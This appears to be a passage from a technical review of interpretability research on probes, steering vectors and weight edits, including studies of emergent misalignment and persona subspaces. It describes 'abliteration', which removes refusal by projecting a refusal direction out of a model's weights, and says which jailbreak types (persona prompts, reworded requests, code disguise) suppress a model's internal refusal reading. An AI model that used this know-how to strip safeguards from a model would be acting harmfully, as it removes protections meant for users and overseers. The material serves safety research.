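Suppose a layer has two activations, and true and false statements produce two overlapping clouds of points. In both clouds, the first activation has a standard deviation of 10 and the second has a standard deviation of 1. The mean for true statements minus the mean for false ones is (4, 3).

Probes are usually scored by AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a random true statement a higher reading than a random false one. Random guessing gives 0.5. Suppose also that the model's behaviour depends on how far a push moves the activations along the line between the two averages. The table compares three directions, assuming normal distributions and a push of length 1.

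| Direction | Coefficients | AUROC as a probe | Movement along the difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| First axis | (1, 0) | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Best probe | (0.01, 1.00) | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| Difference of means | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.67 | 1.00 |

The best probe gives the first activation almost no weight, because a difference of 4 is hard to detect against a spread of 10. That isn't a reason to give it so little weight in a steering vector.

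Both directions belong to one family,

w ∝ (Σ + γI)⁻¹ d,

where d is the difference of means, Σ is the covariance within each group, I is the identity matrix and γ sets how far to ignore the covariance. With γ = 0, the formula divides 4 by 100 and 3 by 1 and gives the best probe, (0.04, 3) before rescaling. As γ grows, w approaches d. Multiplying (0.04, 3) by Σ gives (4, 3) again, so one can recover the difference of means from the probe, but only by using the covariance.

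Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested directions along this range in three chat models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They compared steering effects at strengths that disturbed predictions on neutral text equally, so that no direction would appear more effective just because it disturbed the model more. For both truthfulness and sentiment, probing worked best with γ close to the average variance within each group, where AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. Steering worked best with γ between 10 and 316 times that variance.

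The best probe steered the model about as well as the difference of means for sentiment, but less well for truthfulness, where it changed the model's preference for true answers only 21 to 64 per cent as much. The best steering direction still lay closer to the difference of means than to the probe in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The directions all come from the formula, so a probe trained in another way may behave somewhat differently.

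Personality traits show a similar gap. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, had Llama 3.3 70B answer a questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, which gave every character a score on five standard traits. They fitted directions that predicted these scores from activations. Directions fitted to the last token of the prompt cleanly separated adjectives associated with high levels of each trait from those associated with low levels.

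Frising and Balcells tested steering by giving the model five extraverted and five introverted statements and asking it to choose the five that fitted it best. A direction fitted to the average activation over the prompt shifted these choices reliably, but the last-token direction did not, even though last-token directions had separated the adjectives well. When the prompt also described an extraverted character, steering had no observable effect. Steering also seemed to have little effect on open-ended answers, though they judged those by inspection.

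Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found that the separation between positive and negative examples did not predict steering success across 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. The correlation was −0.045, which is indistinguishable from zero. The kind of behaviour mattered more, with steered replies averaging 90.8 out of 100 for personality traits but only 51.4 for imitating public figures, which also requires knowledge of the person.

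This is weaker evidence against probes than it may seem, because separation doesn't measure how easily a probe can tell the two groups apart. In the example above, the averages are always 5 apart, but the groups would be much easier to tell apart if the spread were smaller. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that a different measure, "linear accessibility", does predict steering success to some extent. Linear accessibility is high when a concept's direction lines up with the model's final output layer. After allowing for depth, its correlation with steering success was 0.507 over 130 observations, which leaves about three quarters of the remaining variation unexplained. Still, the result suggests that steering depends on whether the rest of the model can use a direction.

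Later layers can also undo a change to the activations. In *Stories in Space* (2026), adding a probe's direction at one layer changed the activations there, but the effect faded within a few layers and the model's behaviour stayed the same. When probe directions were added over a range of layers, the effect reached the output.

### Recognising harm without refusing

A weight edit can change behaviour while leaving a related probe almost unaffected. The clearest case involves "abliterated" models, which are chat models that someone has edited so that they no longer refuse. The edit starts from an activation direction r of length 1 that promotes refusal. It replaces each matrix W that writes to the activations with

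W − rrᵀW,

so that the matrix's output has no component along r. The difference vector is therefore −rrᵀW, a vector in weight space built directly from an activation direction.

Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, compared base, chat and abliterated versions of four small models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. In each of the 12 models, a direction fitted to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts could detect harmful requests, with an average AUROC of 0.982. The abliterated versions' AUROCs were within 0.003 of the chat versions', so removing refusal left the information about harm almost as easy to read.

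A harm probe alone would not detect this edit's effect on the model's safety, and the model's behaviour alone might wrongly suggest that it could no longer recognise harmful requests. In the pruning study by Orgad and colleagues, the pruned models could similarly still recognise harmful content that they could no longer write fluently.

AUROC varied by at most 0.013 between the three versions of each model, so the base versions also contained the information that harm probes use. A high AUROC for a harm probe is therefore not evidence that a model has had safety training or will act on what the probe detects.

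Despite their high AUROC, the directions also missed about 20 per cent of harmful prompts on average when the threshold was set to flag only 1 per cent of harmless ones.

Refusal and harmfulness also have separate directions within one model. Jiachen Zhao and colleagues found a harmfulness direction at the last token of the user's request and a refusal direction at the template tokens that follow it. Steering along each direction affected behaviour differently. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) built on this work in *HARC* by measuring the angle between the two directions at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The directions were most similar around layer 12 of 32 and diverged most in the late layers.

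At layer 27, the effect on the harmfulness and refusal directions depended on the type of jailbreak. Prompts that gave the model an unrestricted persona suppressed the refusal reading but left the harmfulness reading high. Reworded requests suppressed the harmfulness reading but left the refusal reading high, and requests disguised as code suppressed both. With persona prompts and reworded requests, the harmfulness reading was high again while the model was writing its harmful reply.

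The layer therefore matters when interpreting an edit. In the middle layers, pushing activations along either the harmfulness or the refusal direction also moves them along the other, so an edit there could look like a change to harmfulness when it mainly affects refusal. In late layers, the two readings can move separately, so late-layer readings would help to interpret a safety vector such as the one in RESTA. If harmless fine-tuning lowers the refusal reading and adding the vector restores it, while the harmfulness reading stays constant, the vector probably acts on refusal.

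### Why overlapping groups can be separable

An AUROC of 0.98 can be consistent with the activation test in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, where the main directions of harmful and harmless prompts overlapped heavily. In the example with true and false statements, both groups vary most along the first axis, so their main directions are identical, with an overlap of 1. A probe can still separate the groups almost perfectly by using the second axis.

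Main directions describe how activations spread out within a group. A probe needs a direction along which the groups differ by a lot relative to that spread, and each group may hardly vary along that direction. In Llorente-Saguer's models, the harm direction was on average 82 degrees from the main direction of variation among harmless prompts, with only about 2 per cent of its squared length lying along that main direction. Such an angle is normal in a space with so many dimensions, but it means that a comparison of main directions could easily miss the difference between harmful and harmless prompts.

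Separability doesn't imply that someone could delete the direction without affecting anything else, or that training a model to behave badly would change its weights along a matching direction. Testing either claim requires interventions.

### A persona subspace in activations

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tests the same subspace in activations and in weight updates. The study looks for a general representation of what kind of character is speaking. If harmful fine-tuning on a narrow topic shifts that representation, it could affect behaviour on every topic.

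The researcher took replies from four unrelated domains, including code and sport, and ran each one through Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct twice. One system prompt described the speaker as dangerously reckless, and the other described the same speaker as careful. The reply's wording was identical both times, so any difference in its activations came from the description. The main differences in each domain formed a subspace with four dimensions out of 5,120. These subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with 0.0008 for random ones.

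Subspaces for writing style, built in the same way, overlapped even more across domains, at 0.80, so the useful comparison is between the shared persona directions and the shared style directions. Their overlap was only 0.18, so most of what the persona contrast picked out was not style.

The researchers chose the subspace before any harmful fine-tuning, then removed it in different ways. The table shows broad misalignment on questions unrelated to the training data.

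| What the researcher removed | Without removal (%) | With removal (%) | With a random subspace removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The subspace from activations, throughout training | 27.7 | 0.0 | 27.5 |
| The subspace from weight gradients, throughout training | 26.7 | 26.6 | – |

Removing the subspace from activations during training completely prevented broad misalignment. Adding it to the original model caused misalignment, as described in the earlier discussion of random controls. Removing it from the activations of an already misaligned model eliminated only 36 per cent of the misalignment. The subspace seems necessary for misalignment to form in this setting, but the finished model may also express misalignment in other ways.

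The subspace also overlapped with a direction associated with the model's usual assistant character. To check whether this overlap explained the result, the researcher removed only the part of the subspace at right angles to that direction, and misalignment was still zero.

The second row of the table is the more surprising one for weight edits. This may be because the output of a frozen weight can still change when its input does. If u is a direction in the subspace and z is the input to a writing matrix W, the output along u is uᵀWz. Removing u from the gradient keeps uᵀW fixed. Suppose uᵀW is (1, 0) and training elsewhere changes z from (0.2, 1) to (0.9, 1). The output along u rises from 0.2 to 0.9 even though no weight update pointed along u. Removing u from the activations would block this change, wherever it came from.

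The comparison between the two rows is not perfectly controlled, because training updated seven kinds of weight matrix in the activation experiment but only the two kinds that write to the activations in the gradient experiment. The weight directions are also somewhat relevant. When training could use only the part of the gradient inside the subspace, broad misalignment still reached 11.5 per cent, although the model learned the narrow task less well.

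### Three weight edits that failed

The same study then tested weight edits meant to remove the misalignment from finished models. The first edit was meant to remove a standing tendency to misbehave without removing the ability to portray a bad character. If the two were separable, the edit should have reduced misalignment more than it reduced that ability. It did not, although this test had little statistical power.

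The second edit subtracted the persona component from the weight change that fine-tuning had produced. That component made up only 0.3 per cent of the total change, and subtracting it didn't selectively reduce broad misalignment in any of three models.

In the third, the researcher removed the persona directions from the output of the writing matrices, then added the subspace back to the activations in increasing amounts. The edited model became misaligned at the same amount as the unedited model, though it should have needed more if it had lost the tendency. When the researcher extracted the persona directions again from the edited model, about 97 per cent of the result lay inside the subspace that the edit was supposed to have removed.

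All three edits translated activation directions into weights in the same way, by using them directly as output directions of the writing matrices. The failures are therefore evidence only against that translation, and another might work. This part of the study also measured only changes in the probabilities of fixed answers and did not judge freely written replies.

The study found more promising weight directions by examining how fine-tuning had changed three published misaligned models. Preventing a new fine-tune from using the directions these models shared lowered its preference for misaligned answers by 0.54 on a log-probability scale, compared with 0.15 for a random subspace of the same rank. But the evidence was borderline when the analysis treated each prompt as one observation (p = 0.052), and the constraint greatly weakened the model's ability to portray a bad character on request.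 The study did not compare these weight directions with the activation subspace, so the idea that both represent the same concept remains an interpretation.

The successful activation intervention has a similar weakness. It prevented broad misalignment, but the model's score for the narrow harmful task also fell, from 0.902 to zero. Both outcomes come from the same alignment ratings, so anything that made all replies look harmless would lower both. Removing the subspace may have left the model unable to represent a bad character at all. The results also come from one model trained with LoRA, in a version that had already been through alignment training.

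The fine-tuning method can change whether the persona is involved. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code. Low-rank LoRA produced misaligned replies 3.4 per cent of the time and could move the model towards the persona direction (cosine similarity 0.17 at rank 1). Full fine-tuning on the same data produced misaligned replies 0.3 per cent of the time and moved the model slightly away from that direction (cosine similarity −0.10). Both runs would define an "insecure code vector", but they can move the model in opposite directions relative to the persona.

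### What the gradient controls show

The persona study also measured whether the first step of training on insecure code already pushes a model towards broad misalignment. The researcher took pairs of aligned and misaligned answers to unrelated questions and computed the direction of weight change that would make the misaligned answers relatively more likely. The table compares that direction with the first training step on different data.

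| Data for the first training step | Cosine similarity with the direction towards misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Insecure code with the link between prompts and answers destroyed | 0.0316 |
| Ordinary harmless chat | 0.0233 |
| Insecure code | 0.0192 |
| None (random direction) | 0.0000029 |

The gradient step for harmless chat scores higher on relevance to misalignment than the step for insecure code, even though the insecure code step scores more than 6,000 times as high as a random direction. Gradients from real text evidently share something that random directions lack, so a matched random control alone would have been badly misleading here.

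A narrower effect remained under a better control, which presented the same insecure code as teaching material for a security course. The first training step on this version pushed the model less towards misaligned answers than a first step on the ordinary insecure code. The difference was in this direction in 69 per cent of 75 groups of prompts, but it was only about 7 per cent as large as the push the two datasets shared. After 375 steps, the difference didn't appear in freely written replies. Models trained on the ordinary insecure code gave misaligned replies 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, and those trained on the teaching version did so 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of the time.

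### Components shared by misaligned models

If training on different harmful data changes the same internal components, that is some evidence that the resulting difference vectors share a mechanism. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous extreme-sports advice. For each copy, they found an activation direction that separated misaligned from aligned answers. They then transferred the output of one attention head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original, and ranked 368 heads by how far each shifted the original model's activations along that direction.

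Three heads appeared in the top five for all three models. If every head were equally likely to appear, three random lists of five would share about 0.001 heads on average. In practice, some heads are more likely to appear because they have more influence on the chosen layer regardless of training, but the agreement is still striking.

Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the output of each model's own top five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model. For comparison, they did the same with randomly chosen heads, replacing the same number in each layer.

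| Training data | Misaligned replies (%) | Top five heads replaced (%) | Random heads replaced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Financial advice | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Extreme sports advice | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

The heads therefore contribute to the behaviour, and the replies did not become less coherent. The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable. Inserting their output from one model into another restored, on average, between 59 and 119 per cent of the effect that the receiving model's own heads had on its preference for misaligned answers.

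The persona study also found agreement in activations. After removing a component common to the models, it measured how closely their activation shifts agreed. Three published fine-tunes on the same three subjects scored 0.90, while random adapters of matched size scored 0.11.

This doesn't show that the weight changes themselves agree. A head's output can change because fine-tuning altered the head or because earlier layers now send it different inputs, and replacing the output doesn't distinguish the two. Also, all three datasets consist of bad advice, and Askin and colleagues found that misalignment spreads more easily within a task than across tasks, so the shared heads might be important for giving advice in general. Ranking the heads for a model fine-tuned on good advice would test this.

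The generation test used nine prompts, and all the answers used to define the directions came from the medical model. The three models also shared an ancestor and training settings. Repeating the experiment with new seeds and a harmful task other than advice would make a much stronger case for a general mechanism.

### Behaviour that returns while the edit stays

Fine-tuning can reverse the effect of a weight edit without reversing the edit itself. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) applied full or partial versions of the abliteration edit to five chat models to remove refusal, which lowered the average refusal rate for harmful requests from 90 to 6 per cent. They then fine-tuned all the weights on a general instruction dataset in which roughly 0.1 per cent of the answers were refusals. The refusal rate rose to 61 per cent, and on average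 the edit lost 69 per cent of its effect.

To see whether training had simply put the old weights back, they compared the edit E with the later change U. The fraction of the edit that U reverses is

−(U·E) / ‖E‖².

For example, if the edit is (−2, 0) and later training adds (0.01, 3), the fraction is 0.02/4, or 0.5 per cent. The second change is larger than the first, but almost none of it points back towards the original weights. In the real models, training never reversed more than 0.79 per cent of the edit, so they must have recovered refusal mostly through other changes to their weights.

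Fine-tuning doesn't always bring refusal back. After reinforcement learning on a different dataset, the average refusal rate was still only 7 per cent. Glass and colleagues suggest that the edit's effect fades when later training rewards the opposite behaviour. They did not test this by varying the number of refusals in the data, or check whether refusal, once it returned, still depended on the original activation direction.

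The amount of a difference vector in a model's weights doesn't measure how much of the behaviour the model shows. Two models can both contain nearly all of a "refusal removal" edit, while one refuses 6 per cent of harmful requests and the other 61 per cent. The vector's effect depends on the other weights, so it is more accurate to say that it removes refusal from a particular model.

### Problems with using probes as the standard

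Probes inherit confounds from their data, just as weight vectors do. In Llorente-Saguer's study, every harmful prompt in the main dataset ended with a full stop, whereas almost none of the harmless ones did. A classifier that used only the final punctuation had an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before fitting any directions, but a researcher who missed the confound could have reported a nearly perfect "harm" direction that detected full stops.

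The direction a probe finds also depends on how activations are extracted. With the same prompts and layer, the direction from the last token of the prompt template was on average 73 degrees from the direction based on the largest activations across the whole prompt. Each direction detected harm well, with an AUROC above 0.9 even on the other kind of activation. Deleting the last-token direction and fitting a new probe to the largest activations changed that probe's AUROC by no more than 0.02. A weight edit could therefore lower one accurate harm probe's reading and leave another's unchanged. Neither result alone would establish whether the edit had affected the model's recognition of harm.

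Sometimes the usual extraction method finds no direction. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tried to extract an "evil" vector from gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. The method needs examples of evil replies, but the model refused to write any. They then extracted an activation vector from a fine-tuned variant and added it to the original model. This brought out the trait, although some refusals remained in the model's written reasoning. A failed extraction may therefore reflect the model's refusal to supply examples rather than the absence of a direction.

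In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue that a model's behaviour can't identify a unique steering vector, because one can always add a component that has no effect on later layers. The previous section described a similar case, in which different shifts had equal effects. A successful steering experiment therefore can't establish that its vector is the model's own direction for the concept.

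Their experiments are less decisive than this argument. They added random perpendicular vectors of length 1 to steering vectors for five traits in two models, and most of the resulting differences in behaviour were negligible by a standard measure. The strength of this evidence depends on the length of the original steering vector. If it has length 10, the new vector has a cosine similarity of 0.995 with the original, so we would expect similar behaviour.

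They also compared differences of means with the main directions of variation in the same activations. For sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.54 but similar steering effects. This supports their argument only if both vectors clearly change sentiment compared with no steering, because two ineffective vectors would also produce similar scores.

The formal proof covers small edits, for which the rest of the model is approximately linear, and uses a component that has no effect on the output of later layers for a given prompt. Two vectors would be interchangeable everywhere only if the same component had no effect on any prompt, which is a much stronger condition. Testing varied prompts can therefore rule out some of the alternatives. For example, one vector might change sentiment in reviews but not in letters, while another changes it in both.
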